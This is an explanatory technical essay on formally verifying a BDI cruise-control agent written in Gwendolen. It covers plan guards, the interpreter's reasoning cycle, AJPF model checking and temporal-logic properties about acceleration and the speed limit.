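# Verifying BDI agents that drive vehicles: what plan selection guarantees and what it leaves to the control system

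## Rational agents and the control systems beneath them

A BDI agent is a program written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions: the facts it has on record, the outcomes it should bring about, and the courses of action it has committed to. Engineers have tried such programs as the decision-making part of spacecraft, unmanned aircraft and robots. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes one that drives a simulated car at the speed limit behind other traffic. These agents are attractive because software can check them over every combination of inputs they might receive. The difficulty is that the agent only picks an action, and ordinary control code works the throttle and brakes to carry it out.

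### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The BDI model began as the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. He argued in the 1980s that intentions play a part in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires together cannot fill. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the account into a design for a machine. They started from the observation that thinking takes time and the world may change meanwhile. An agent that recalculated its best option at every instant would often finish too late. People avoid this by committing to plans. Someone who plans to attend a meeting stops considering whether to go, works out how to get there, and dismisses without much thought anything that would make her miss it.

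For this to work, plans have to be fairly stable, because an agent that constantly reconsiders its plans saves no effort. Plans should also be partial. A person can decide to buy a book and work out later how to get to the shop and how to pay. But no plan made on incomplete information should be irrevocable, so the design includes an override that reopens a plan when certain kinds of problems or opportunities arise. Bratman and colleagues give no formula for setting its sensitivity. If the override is too sensitive, plans no longer save any effort, but the agent misses important things if it isn't sensitive enough.

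Georgeff and Lansky (1987) had already described a working system in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*. They used this system, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), to control a mobile robot called Flakey at the research institute SRI International. PRS has a database of current beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures, and a stack of the procedures under way, which serve as its intentions. In their scenario, a robot on its way to fetch a wrench detects a malfunction light, deals with the fault, and then resumes the errand. They motivate the design with the example of driving to the airport. Which turn-off and lane to take and when to slow down depend on information that arrives during the drive, so it makes little sense to fix every action beforehand.

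In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) used air-traffic management to explain why such a system needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are the information it has gathered so far, which it must store because no single reading covers the whole wind field. Its desires, which agent programmers usually call "goals", are the objectives it must store, such as landing a particular flight at 19:00. Its intention is the course of action it has currently chosen, which it must store because it can neither recalculate everything at each change nor ignore changes altogether. They preferred the word "belief" to "knowledge" because a belief may be false. One of their examples is an assumption about sensor accuracy that fails in practice, which is also relevant to cars.

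The interpreter for a BDI agent runs in a loop. On each pass it reads the queue of new events, lists the options they open up, and adds the ones it selects to the agent's intentions. It then executes an action if one is due, collects any events that have since occurred, and drops goals that have succeeded or become impossible. In the practical version, the options are plans from a library that the programmer wrote in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a guard (a condition that must hold before the agent may select the plan) and a body of actions or subgoals. Rao and Georgeff also restricted beliefs to plain facts about the present, with no "either-or" or "if-then" statements. A general theorem prover might take unboundedly long to reach a conclusion, and an agent in a changing world cannot wait that long.

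Builders still lacked an exact account of what such a program does at each step. The logics that theorists used to specify BDI agents were too complex for practical proof, and the implemented systems simply treated beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. Rao (1996) set out to close this gap with a formal semantics for a programming language, AgentSpeak(L). Later BDI languages, including Jason and Gwendolen, also have beliefs, goals and plans. The cruise-control agent is written in Gwendolen. Despite the psychological vocabulary, a belief is an entry in a database, and an intention is a plan that the interpreter has started but not finished.

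### The two parts of the vehicle

Much of what a car does from moment to moment requires no beliefs or goals. To hold a steady speed, a feedback controller measures the current speed, compares it with the target and adjusts the throttle, repeating this many times a second. Engineers describe such loops with equations and can prove many of their properties by mathematical analysis. In their textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher call such a system adaptive, and reserve "autonomous" for one whose behaviour does not depend only on its immediate surroundings. They count both driving in a single lane and avoiding obstacles as essentially adaptive. Choosing a route or deciding to stop for petrol is different, because the reasons may lie outside the car's immediate surroundings. They concede that the line between adaptive and autonomous is often hard to draw.

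Feedback control works poorly where behaviour has to change abruptly. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a ruptured fuel line, where the system has to detect the rupture and switch valves to bring another line into use. It cannot do this through a series of small corrections. The design therefore pairs a control system, which runs the tight loops of sensing and reacting, with a rational agent above it, which makes the discrete choices that a human driver would otherwise make, such as whether to accelerate or overtake. The agent is "rational" in the sense that it has explicit reasons for each choice, in the form of beliefs and goals that an engineer can inspect, though the choices may still be bad.

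Everything else in the car is a non-rational component, meaning a part that senses, computes or acts without beliefs and goals. Examples are the speed controller just described, an image classifier that labels a patch of a camera picture as a vehicle, and a route planner that calculates the shortest path to an address. The route planner may do far more computation than the agent, but it counts as non-rational because it returns a path when called and has no goal that the path serves. The agent decides whether to ask for a new route and whether to take it. Dennis and colleagues use the terms "control system" and "non-symbolic code". The broader term "non-rational component" is useful because it includes classifiers, which are not controllers but which the agent depends on just as heavily.

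Most of the reasons for keeping the agent separate from the control system are ordinary software engineering. Writing rules for overtaking and tuning a braking curve are different jobs. Code that mixes them is harder to understand, so mistakes are easier to miss, and it is harder to reuse in another vehicle. Dennis and colleagues also cite evidence that systems built as a single automaton scale worse than agent-based ones as the decisions grow more complex.

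A BDI agent can also help investigators explain an accident or near miss, because it holds the vehicle's information and goals in readable form. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design based on this property for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. In their design, a BDI agent makes the executive decisions, and machine learning is confined to narrower functions such as classifying images. They give worked examples but leave the implementation to future work.

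### Model checking, "always" and "eventually"

A verification tool can also handle a small, separate decision-maker. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to show that a system satisfies a specification. In model checking, a tool called a model checker does this by taking a description that determines all the system's possible executions and testing a logical property against each one. A road test covers only the situations that testers thought to try or happened to meet. When a property fails, the model checker can produce an execution that violates it, which helps the programmer find the cause.

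Model checking is usually applied to a model that somebody has built of the system. Program model checking instead explores the executions of the code itself. Java PathFinder does this for programs that run on Java, using a modified virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try another branch. AJPF adapts Java PathFinder to BDI agents. Program model checking is typically much slower than checking a model, but nobody has to argue that a model resembles the program.

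Properties of a driving program mostly concern a whole journey, so the logic needs operators for time. "Always", written □, means that a statement holds at every moment from now on:

□ (the gap to the car in front is more than two metres)

"Eventually", written ◇, means that a statement holds at some moment, now or later:

◇ (the car is travelling at the speed limit)

Engineers use "always" for safety properties, which a single bad moment is enough to refute. They use "eventually" for progress properties, such as that the car eventually reaches the speed limit. No finite stretch of driving can refute a property like this, because it sets no deadline and the car might still reach the speed limit later. A car that takes three hours satisfies it just as well as one that takes ten seconds.

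Exhaustive checking of this sort relies on the system having a finite number of states. Ten true-or-false beliefs have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can easily check. A car's position and speed, treated as real numbers, can each take infinitely many values.

### The hybrid automaton

Hybrid automata are the traditional way to model motion for a model checker. An ordinary automaton is a set of states with transitions between them. A hybrid automaton also has variables that change continuously while the system is in a state. A simplified cruise control, for example, could have two states, cruising and braking. Flow conditions give the equations of motion in each state. Position changes at a rate equal to the speed, and speed at a rate equal to the acceleration, which is negative during braking. An invariant condition specifies what must stay true for the automaton to remain in a state.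 For cruising, this might be that the gap to the car in front exceeds a safe distance. Once the gap is too small, the automaton must switch to braking, and jump conditions set the initial position and speed in that state.

A model checker for hybrid automata works through the states in turn. For each state, it calculates a bounded region that contains every combination of position and speed the car could reach there. It then carries the combinations possible on exit into the next state, and continues until it has covered all the states. The result therefore concerns the car's positions and speeds.

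Dennis and colleagues nevertheless list four drawbacks for people mainly interested in decision-making. One is that a hybrid automaton is hard to analyse in parts. The region for the braking state depends on the speeds at which the car can enter it, which in turn depend on what was possible while cruising, and so on back through earlier states. In general, one cannot check the braking state alone, and a change to one part of the automaton may invalidate results about the rest.

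Another difficulty is that few classes of hybrid automata have a decidable model-checking problem, that is, one for which some algorithm always returns an answer. The most frequently used class, linear hybrid automata, permits only linear inequalities joined by "and", and its flow conditions may contain rates of change but not the variables themselves. This restriction is so severe that even the toy example violates it, because the rate of change of position is the speed, which is itself a variable. The modeller would therefore have to approximate. On the decision-making side, the modeller has to turn reasoning that a programmer thinks of as one step into a sequence of transitions.

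Those extra transitions add discrete states, which the tools handle poorly in large numbers. The analysis may also split each state into several, one for each region of trajectories through it. The remaining drawback is that the automaton describes the road and the car as well as the software, so it is poorly suited to writing the software alone. The programmer therefore writes the decision-maker in another language, and the model checker verifies a model of it. This is awkward for certification because the regulator is interested in the system that will actually drive.

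Not every tool has all of these limitations. Dennis and colleagues mention PHAVER, which can analyse one subsystem in detail while using a coarser abstraction of the other, and KeYmaera, a theorem prover that accepts much richer conditions than linear ones but usually needs skilled users and a lot of their time. The poor fit with complicated decisions is harder to overcome. Modellers often leave out the decision process and allow any possible choice at each point, and the tool examines them all. This approach is cautious, but it raises false alarms because some of the dangerous journeys it finds begin with a choice that the real decision-maker would have rejected.

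Dennis and colleagues keep the decision-making in full, down to the code, and abstract away the continuous part of the system. The agent receives discrete inputs in every possible combination, including some that no real road would produce. A study of the whole system would try to establish □ ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead establish □ B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that". Similarly, ◇ good becomes ◇ B good. They paraphrase the safety formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens. The formula is slightly stronger than that, because an agent with no information about ice on the road never believes that there is ice, but does not believe that the road is free of it either.

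This is a sensible trade if engineers already trust the control system and mainly want to know whether the agent would choose as a competent human operator would on the same information. Dennis and colleagues report that this is true of many systems they work on. But they note that the guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". Even if a model checker has proved that the agent always chooses correctly given its beliefs, a dirty camera may lead it to believe wrongly that the road is clear, or the brakes may not respond when it decides to use them.

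## How a cruise-control agent selects its plans

The cruise-control agent that Dennis and colleagues wrote for a single motorway lane has one belief rule, one initial goal and seven plans. It receives percepts, which are discrete facts from outside the program, and never handles a speed or a distance. The four percepts are `safe` (the gap to the car in front is large enough), `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. The agent can send three commands, `accelerate`, `brake` and `maintain_speed`. How it gets from percepts to commands depends on its plans and on the fixed routine the Gwendolen interpreter uses to choose among them.

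### The belief rule and the seven plans

Under the belief rule, the agent believes `can_accelerate` when it believes `safe` and believes neither `driver_accelerates` nor `driver_brakes`. The interpreter derives `can_accelerate` from the agent's other beliefs whenever a plan refers to it, rather than receiving it from a sensor.

A Gwendolen agent does not believe something when it has no entry for it and cannot derive it, so the rule treats a missing percept as a false one. If `safe`, the percept about the gap, never arrives, the agent will not accelerate. But if `driver_brakes` never arrives because the pedal sensor is faulty, the agent carries on as though the driver's foot were off the brake.

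In Gwendolen's notation, a plan's trigger comes first, its guard stands in braces and its body follows an arrow. The plan for speeding up looks like this:

`+!at_speed_limit [achieve] : {B can_accelerate} ← perf(accelerate), wait`

The symbol `+!` marks a new goal. A `+` alone marks a belief the agent has gained, and `-` marks one it has lost. Inside a guard, `B` tests for a belief, `G` tests for a goal, and `~` means "not". The word `perf` sends a command to the abstraction engine, the layer that translates between the agent and the control code. The seven plans are described in words below.

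| Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| New goal `at_speed_limit` | Believes `can_accelerate` | Send `accelerate`, then wait |
| New goal `at_speed_limit` | Does not believe `can_accelerate` | Suspend until `can_accelerate` |
| Gains belief `at_speed_limit` | Believes `can_accelerate` and `at_speed_limit` | Send `maintain_speed` |
| Loses belief `at_speed_limit` | Has no goal `at_speed_limit` and does not believe it | Adopt the goal `at_speed_limit` |
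| Loses belief `safe` | Believes neither `driver_brakes` nor `safe` | Send `brake` |
| Gains belief `driver_accelerates` | Believes `safe` and `driver_accelerates`, but not `driver_brakes` | Send `accelerate` |
| Gains belief `driver_brakes` | Believes `driver_brakes` | Send `brake` |

The agent starts with the goal of being at the speed limit. If it can accelerate, it sends the command, waits, and checks whether it has reached the limit. If it cannot, it suspends work on the goal until it can. The suspension affects only that intention, so the agent can still respond to a closing gap or a foot on the brake.

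When the car reaches the limit, the agent sends `maintain_speed` only if it believes `can_accelerate`. It therefore sends nothing if the driver reached the limit using the pedal and is still pressing it. If the speed later drops, the agent adopts its original goal again. The guard on the plan for doing so checks that the agent does not already have the goal, which prevents duplicates when the speed hovers around the limit.

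Some guards seem to repeat their own triggers. For instance, the plan triggered by losing the belief `safe` also requires that the agent does not currently believe `safe`. This check matters because an event may wait several turns before the interpreter reaches it. If the gap has reopened by then, the guard fails and the agent does not brake for a hazard that no longer exists.

The driver can override the agent more freely with the brake than with the accelerator. Touching either pedal makes `can_accelerate` false, which stops the agent from accelerating on its own. Pressing the brake always leads to a `brake` command. Pressing the accelerator leads to an `accelerate` command only if the agent believes the gap is safe (`safe`). If it loses that belief while the driver is still accelerating, it brakes. If both pedal percepts arrive together, the plan guards make the agent brake.

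Plans like these run when a belief changes, and do not run again just because the condition persists. Suppose the driver is already braking when the agent loses the belief `safe`. The braking plan does not run, because its guard requires that the driver is not braking. If the driver then releases the pedal while the gap is still too small, the agent sends no new `brake` command, because no plan is triggered by the loss of `driver_brakes`. Whether the car keeps slowing depends on how the control code treats the last command it received. An agent that has never believed `safe` will not accelerate, but it will not brake either, because the braking plan is triggered only by losing that belief.

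### One turn of the reasoning cycle

Dennis (2024), in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, sets out the routine by which the interpreter runs such a program. MCAPL is the software package that contains both Gwendolen and the AJPF model checker. The manual is more recent than the cruise-control agent, so some details may differ from the interpreter that first ran it. On each turn, the interpreter does the following:

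1. It selects an intention. It takes the unfinished intentions in turn and skips any that it has suspended. If it has suspended all of them, the agent sleeps until something changes.
2. It looks for plans. If the intention begins with a goal or event that has no plan yet, the interpreter collects every plan whose trigger matches and whose guard holds. If steps remain from an earlier plan, it simply continues with them.
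3. It chooses one of these plans and puts its body on the intention.
4. It executes a single step, such as sending a command, adopting a goal or suspending the intention.
5. It perceives. It fetches the current percepts, compares them with the agent's beliefs and creates an intention for each fact that has appeared or disappeared. It then turns any messages from other agents into intentions too.

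In ordinary Gwendolen, a percept takes two turns to become a belief, because the interpreter first creates an intention to add it. The cruise-control agent uses features of EASS, a variant for physical systems that removes this delay by writing percepts straight into the belief base at the end of the turn. Any plan that responds to the new belief still has to wait for a later turn.

The delay in the ordinary language can matter. Dennis gives the example of a robot searching a grid for rubble. The robot has checked every square and just picked up the last piece, but has not yet recorded that it is holding anything. It has no plan for when it has finished searching and is holding nothing, so for a moment no plan applies, even though the robot has made no mistake.

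If several plans apply, the interpreter takes the one the programmer listed first, unless an application overrides this default. In the single-lane agent, two plans never apply at once, because the goal has two plans with opposite guards and every other trigger has only one plan. The order of the plans in the file therefore doesn't matter. The order in which the interpreter takes the intentions still can, because the agent may have a half-finished acceleration plan and an unhandled loss of `safe` at the same time.

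If no plan applies, the outcome depends on whether the trigger was a goal or a change in belief. The interpreter discards a change in belief, on the assumption that most such changes need no response. For example, the cruise-control agent has no plan for gaining `safe`, and discarding that event does no harm. If the trigger was a goal, the interpreter issues a warning, marks the goal as a problem and looks for a plan to deal with it. Dennis notes that most programs have no such plan, so the interpreter can keep searching forever. The cruise-control agent avoids this because one of its two plans for the goal always applies. Without the plan that suspends the goal, the car would work on an empty road but have this problem as soon as it came too close to another car.

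### A short drive, turn by turn

The following table shows the agent on an invented drive. The car starts below the limit, gets too close to the car in front, drops back, reaches the limit and then slows on a hill before the driver brakes. Each row is one turn of the cycle. The table omits turns when the agent only waits, rechecks its goal, resumes a suspended intention or discards an event. The goal column gives the agent's goal at the start of the turn.

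| Turn | New percepts | Beliefs | Goal | Selected plan | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `safe` appears | `safe`, `can_accelerate` | `at_speed_limit` | Pursue the goal by accelerating | `accelerate` |
| 2 | `safe` disappears | None | `at_speed_limit` | Respond to the loss of `safe` | `brake` |
| 3 | No change | None | `at_speed_limit` | Suspend until `can_accelerate` | None |
| 4 | `safe` appears | `safe`, `can_accelerate` | `at_speed_limit` | Pursue the goal by accelerating | `accelerate` |
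| 5 | `at_speed_limit` appears | `safe`, `can_accelerate`, `at_speed_limit` | `at_speed_limit` | Respond to reaching the limit | `maintain_speed` |
| 6 | `at_speed_limit` disappears | `safe`, `can_accelerate` | None | Respond to falling below the limit | None (adopts the goal) |
| 7 | No change | `safe`, `can_accelerate` | `at_speed_limit` | Pursue the goal by accelerating | `accelerate` |
| 8 | `driver_brakes` appears | `safe`, `driver_brakes` | `at_speed_limit` | Respond to the driver's braking | `brake` |

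The agent keeps its goal when it brakes on turn 2, because braking belongs to a separate intention that ends once the agent has sent the command. The intention to reach the speed limit remains, and the interpreter suspends it on turn 3 because the agent cannot accelerate.

Between turns 3 and 4, the interpreter has to detect that it can resume the suspended intention. The agent derives `can_accelerate` from other beliefs, so it never arrives as a percept. The toolkit beneath Gwendolen therefore resumes suspended intentions when it handles perception, so that the interpreter can retest the conditions they were waiting for. Once `can_accelerate` is true, the body of the suspending plan is complete. The goal is still unmet, so the interpreter looks for a plan again, and this time the accelerating plan's guard holds.

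The goal disappears between turns 5 and 6. After the agent sends `maintain_speed`, the interpreter returns to the older intention, finds that the agent now believes `at_speed_limit` and drops the goal. The agent then has no goal to pursue until it loses that belief. After losing it, the agent needs one turn to adopt the goal again and another to send `accelerate`.

### An achieve goal in place of a maintenance goal

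Gwendolen has two types of goal, perform goals and achieve goals, but no type for keeping something true, such as staying at the speed limit. With a perform goal, the interpreter finds a plan, runs it and drops the goal without checking the result. If `at_speed_limit` were a perform goal, the agent would send `accelerate` once, wait, and drop the goal even if the car were still well below the limit. With an achieve goal, the interpreter checks after each attempt whether the agent believes the goal is true, and looks for a plan again if the agent doesn't. If the agent already believes the goal is true at the start, the interpreter doesn't look for a plan.

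An agent with a maintenance goal tries to keep a condition true over time, and it keeps the goal even while the condition is satisfied. The cruise-control agent instead drops its goal on success and adopts it again on failure. The two approaches can produce much the same behaviour, but in the cruise-control program the lasting commitment to the speed limit comes from a single plan, which responds to losing `at_speed_limit`. A simpler car program by Dennis has no such plan. It accelerates until it reaches the limit, sends `maintain_speed` and never adopts the goal again, so it relies on the control code to hold the speed from then on.

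The difference also limits what an investigator could learn from the agent's goals. When the car is cruising properly at the limit, this agent's list of goals is empty, so an investigator would have to look at the plans or the command history to find out why the car is travelling at that speed.

An agent can pursue a maintenance goal by reacting to a breach or by preventing one. To react, it only has to detect that the condition has failed and try to restore it. Preventing a breach requires the agent to predict how its actions or surroundings will affect the condition, and then avoid a harmful action or step in early. On a hill, for example, it would request more power as the road began to rise, before the car slowed. It would need some information about gradients and engines, which the design deliberately keeps out of the agent. The cruise-control agent's plan for the speed limit is purely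 reactive, because it does nothing until `at_speed_limit` no longer holds.

This is acceptable for a speed limit, because a car that drops a little below it for a moment does no harm. Reacting only after a collision would be useless. The braking plan is also reactive, but it responds to a percept that is based on a prediction. In Dennis and colleagues' test simulation, `safe` came from a formula that allows for both cars' braking and for the time a vehicle takes to respond. The agent can therefore lose `safe` while there is still room to stop, but it has to rely on a prediction made outside it.

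### What a guard guarantees

By construction, the interpreter selects a plan only if the plan's guard holds at that moment. This is true for every plan and on any road. If the agent begins its accelerating plan, then when it selected that plan it believed `safe` and believed that neither pedal was down.

However, the interpreter tests the guard only when it selects the plan. On later turns it executes the remaining steps one by one without testing the guard again. In Dennis's formal rules for Gwendolen, an intention stores the event that started it, the remaining steps and the values of any variables, but not the guard. Every turn ends with perception, so the agent's beliefs may change between steps.

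The cruise-control agent largely avoids this problem because each of its commands to the car is the first step of a plan's body. The interpreter selects a plan and executes its first step in the same turn, before it perceives again, so the agent issues the command while holding exactly the beliefs that the guard tested. This helps explain how Dennis and colleagues could prove that the agent believes it is at a safe distance whenever it accelerates.

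The published plan that suspends the goal until `can_accelerate` ends after the wait, so the interpreter has to select a plan again. This takes slightly longer, but it means the guard is checked again before the agent accelerates. If the plan instead had `accelerate` as a second step, the interpreter would confirm `can_accelerate` on one turn and send the command on a later one. If the agent lost the belief `safe` in between, it would accelerate while believing that the gap was too small.

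Other intentions can also interfere with a plan that has a longer body. Dennis shows this with another version of the rubble robot, which should switch on its warning lights, lift the rubble and switch the lights off. It also has a plan to go to a safe square if an alarm sounds. In the example run, the alarm sounds just after the robot finds the rubble. Each plan is sensible on its own, but the interpreter interleaves their steps, so the robot switches on its lights, travels to the safe square, and only then tries to lift the rubble it has left behind.

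Gwendolen lets a programmer lock an intention so that the interpreter works on nothing else until the sequence is finished, and the lane-changing version of the cruise-control agent uses this feature. A lock would have kept the robot beside its rubble. The agent's beliefs can still change during a lock, because the interpreter perceives at the end of every turn, but the response to any new event has to wait. If a car agent held a lock when `safe` disappeared, it would record the loss at once but would not brake until the locked sequence was over.

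Even without a lock, the agent brakes some time after it loses `safe`. The interpreter may first take a step on another intention, and the wait may be longer when more intentions are active. The rules of the reasoning cycle fix the order of events within a turn, but not how long a turn takes. One can count the turns between losing `safe` and sending `brake`, but cannot tell from the program alone how far the car travels in that time.

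## How model checking tests the agent's choices

A guard restricts one plan at the moment the interpreter selects it. Whether a property holds over a whole drive also depends on how the plans interleave and what the agent perceives between steps. AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen programs, tests such a property by running the program in every possible way, given a description of the inputs it might receive.

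### How AJPF searches

Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes the toolkit behind it, a set of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions. To check an agent, the user runs the interpreter on Java PathFinder's virtual machine instead of an ordinary one. The plans and the reasoning cycle are the same as in normal operation, so the search would also reveal a fault in the interpreter that led to a wrong command. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that the checking happens off-line and does not slow the agent down in operation.

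When execution can continue in several ways, Java PathFinder follows one and later returns to try the others. It compares each new state with those it has already visited, and stops following a path that leads back to one of them. AJPF adds a controller for systems with more than one agent. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), which concerns agents that work within organisations, describes how the search branches wherever the controller could run any of several agents next.

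AJPF tests the property each time the interpreter reports a new state to the model checker, which by default happens whenever the agent advances its reasoning cycle. If the interpreter reported less often, the agent might form an intention and carry it out between two tests.

AJPF looks for a run that breaks the property. It converts the property's negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads an infinite sequence of states. The automaton accepts a sequence if, while reading it, the automaton passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For example, suppose the property is that the agent believes `safe` whenever it accelerates. Its negation is that at some moment the agent accelerates without believing `safe`. An automaton for this negation needs only two states. It stays in the starting state until it reads such a moment, then moves to an accepting state and remains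 there.

AJPF then advances the program and the automaton together, so each step of the search produces a pair of one program state and one automaton state. Any run that the automaton accepts is a counterexample, because it satisfies the negation of the property. If AJPF exhausts the pairs without finding a counterexample, the property holds on every run. AJPF builds the pairs as it searches, so it can stop at the first counterexample without constructing the rest.

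Dennis shows a failed check in the MCAPL manual. One agent holds a block and a second holds a flag, and the property is that the second agent eventually believes it is holding the block. The automaton for the negated property has one state besides its start, in which the second agent does not believe this. AJPF reports a path through seven program states that all match that automaton state. On this path, the second agent puts down the flag, performs an action with a random result and goes to sleep. The first agent then puts down the block, which wakes the second, but the second goes back to sleep without picking the block up. The user can save the list of choices that produced this path and replay it in the ordinary interpreter to see what went wrong.

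### Where the program branches

Model checking is worthwhile only if the program can run in more than one way. Dennis gives the example of a program that prints the numbers from one to ten, which a single test would be enough to check. BDI languages generally have no built-in randomness, so the runs of an agent program usually differ only in the order in which agents act, if there are several, and in the percepts or messages each agent receives.

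The agent gets all its information from an environment, which is normally a vehicle or a simulator. AJPF can only search Java code, so the user has to write a substitute environment in Java. In the manual's example "Cars on a Motorway", two cars start from rest, and their behaviour depends on what they perceive from this environment. The first car accelerates when it perceives `started`, waits until it perceives `at_speed_limit`, and then sends the second car a message to do the same. After reaching the limit, each car performs `maintain_speed` and `finished`.

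Model checking an agent against a copy of the simulator can achieve no more than running the system once. In such a copy, the environment raises the car's speed by one unit each time the car accelerates, and supplies the percept `at_speed_limit` when the speed reaches five. If the cars and the environment take strict turns, this system can run in only one way. Varying the acceleration at random would allow other runs, but a random real number would create a branch for every value it might take. More detailed models of the road are also harder to write correctly.

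Dennis instead starts from the agent's inputs. The first car's program responds to two percepts, so the environment supplies a random selection of them: neither, `started` alone, `at_speed_limit` alone, or both. AJPF follows all four branches. The selection doesn't depend on what the car has done, so the car may perceive that it is at the speed limit without ever having accelerated, or accelerate forever without reaching it.

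This environment is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every input the real world could produce and some that it could not. If the agent behaves correctly on every sequence of inputs the environment allows, it also behaves correctly on the sequences a real road would produce. But when a check fails, the counterexample may depend on inputs that could never occur together, so someone has to judge whether it matters.

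When Dennis and colleagues checked the cruise-control agent, they included situations in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. A driver is unlikely to do this, but a faulty sensor could report it, so they leave open whether the real world could produce this combination.

Properties about progress mostly fail in such an environment. "If the first car accelerates, it eventually reaches the speed limit" is false, because in some runs the percept never arrives. To prove something useful, Dennis makes the missing connection a condition:

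□ (A accelerate → ◇ B at_speed_limit) → ◇ A finished

Here A marks an action and B a belief. The formula means that if accelerating always leads eventually to the belief that the car is at the limit, then the car eventually finishes. In a run where neither percept ever arrives, the car never accelerates, so the condition is trivially true, but the car never finishes. The printed formula therefore holds only if the environment also gets the car started.

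The manual's environment is also restricted to drawing new percepts only after the agent has acted, as Dennis and colleagues describe for their satellite study. If the agent looks again before acting, it gets the same percepts as before. This shrinks the search, and the justification is that the agent reasons much faster than actions and changes in the world happen.

The restriction makes the environment omit some timings that can occur in reality. For example, after the cruise-control agent reaches the limit and sends `maintain_speed`, its percepts can change immediately, but not a minute later, when the agent has dropped its goal and is idle. A programmer can restrict the environment further, for instance by withholding `at_speed_limit` until the car has accelerated at least once. Dennis warns that this increases the risk of excluding something that would happen in reality. Here, it would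 exclude a car that already exceeds the limit when the driver switches the agent on.

### Properties about beliefs, goals and actions

The formulas that AJPF checks combine "always" and "eventually" with operators that refer to the agent's internal state. The following table defines these operators, with examples from the cruise-control agent.

| Operator | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs, by the rules of its programming language | B can_accelerate |
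| G f | f is among the agent's goals | G at_speed_limit |
| I f | f is among its goals and the agent has selected a plan for it | I at_speed_limit |
| A f | The last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it | A brake |
| P f | f is a percept that currently holds in the environment | P safe |

The belief operator covers derived beliefs as well as stored ones, so B can_accelerate is true whenever the agent's belief rule yields it. The goal and intention operators differ during the short time when the agent has a goal but no plan for it yet. The percept operator refers to the environment the agent is running in. During a check this is the random Java environment, so P safe does not mean that a real gap is safe. The manual also describes an operator for an intention that contains a particular action the agent has yet to take.

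Users can combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", but the language cannot express "for every car" or "for some lane". To state that a robot visits every square of a three-by-three grid, a user has to list all nine squares.

The language also limits how a user can restate "nothing bad happens" as a claim about belief. Its syntax allows only a plain fact after B, without negation, so a user cannot enter the general form □ B ¬bad directly. The user can enter the weaker □ ¬B bad, which means that the agent never believes something bad is happening. The manual's introductory example has this form.

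One way to get a stronger guarantee is to define the good condition as a belief and require the agent to hold it, as with the `safe` belief in the cruise-control program. If the agent receives no information about the gap, it doesn't believe that the gap is unsafe, but it doesn't believe `safe` either. A property that requires `safe` for acceleration will therefore fail if the agent accelerates.

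### The acceleration property

Dennis and colleagues read through the code of the abstraction engine to find every percept it could send to the single-lane agent, which gave them the four listed earlier. With these as random inputs, they report that AJPF proved the following:

□ (A accelerate → B safe)

The agent never accelerates unless it believes that the gap ahead is large enough. Dennis and colleagues took this rule from an existing safety analysis of cruise control. They wanted to show that the agent still obeyed the rule after they added goals and responses to the driver, rather than to repeat that analysis.

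The agent has only seven plans, so a reader can confirm the result without a tool. Both plans that send `accelerate` have guards that require `safe`, either directly or through `can_accelerate`, and both send the command on the same turn that the interpreter tests the guard. This argument doesn't depend on when percepts change, so it holds despite the restriction on new percepts. AJPF is more useful when plans are longer or when programmers keep changing them.

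The formula is harder to interpret than the English sentence. The action operator keeps referring to the agent's last action until the agent takes another. Suppose the agent sends `accelerate` and the car in front then slows down. The agent loses the belief `safe` at the end of the turn and sends `brake` on a later turn. In between, the last action is still `accelerate` but the agent no longer believes `safe`, so the formula, taken literally, is false at that point.

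The manual's definition of the operator uses the same "last action" wording and makes no exception for beliefs that change afterwards. Since Dennis and colleagues report a successful proof, AJPF presumably either did not test the formula in those intermediate states or no longer counted `accelerate` as the last action by then, but the definition does not specify which. The result is therefore best read as a claim about the turn when the agent sends the command, which is also all that the argument from the guards supports.

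Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating such formulas into natural language, so that people without formal training can check them against the system's requirements. The translation would have to be exact about timing, because "while the car is accelerating" and "when the agent sends the command" mean different things.

The property does not require the agent to brake when it loses `safe`, or to accelerate at all, so an agent that never sent a command would satisfy it. It also does not cover what the control code does with `accelerate` once the agent has sent it.

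### A property that fails

Dennis and colleagues do not report checking whether the agent respects the speed limit in the same sense. One might expect that it never accelerates while believing it is at the limit:

□ (A accelerate → ¬B at_speed_limit)

The following analysis of the published program was done by hand, not with AJPF. It takes the action operator to refer to the turn on which the agent sends the command.

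The plan that pursues the goal `at_speed_limit` does not break the property. The goal is an achieve goal, so the interpreter drops it once the agent believes it is at the limit, and does not select the accelerating plan again. The plan that responds to the driver's accelerator pedal can break the property, because its guard requires `safe`, `driver_accelerates` and the absence of `driver_brakes`, but has no condition on the speed limit. A short run is enough to show this. The table omits turns on which the agent sends nothing.

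| Step | New percept | Beliefs | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `safe` | `safe`, `can_accelerate` | `accelerate` |
| 2 | `at_speed_limit` | `safe`, `can_accelerate`, `at_speed_limit` | `maintain_speed` |
| 3 | `driver_accelerates` | `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` | `accelerate` |

At step 3 the agent sends `accelerate` while believing it is at the limit. This run is plausible because it only requires a driver to press the pedal on a clear road. It can also occur in an environment that draws new percepts only after an action, because each new percept in the run can arrive directly after a command.

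Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the designers intended. They wrote the plan so that the driver could override the agent, and they may well have wanted the driver to be able to exceed the limit. In that case the property is wrong, and it should make an exception for the driver:

□ (A accelerate → (¬B at_speed_limit ∨ B driver_accelerates))

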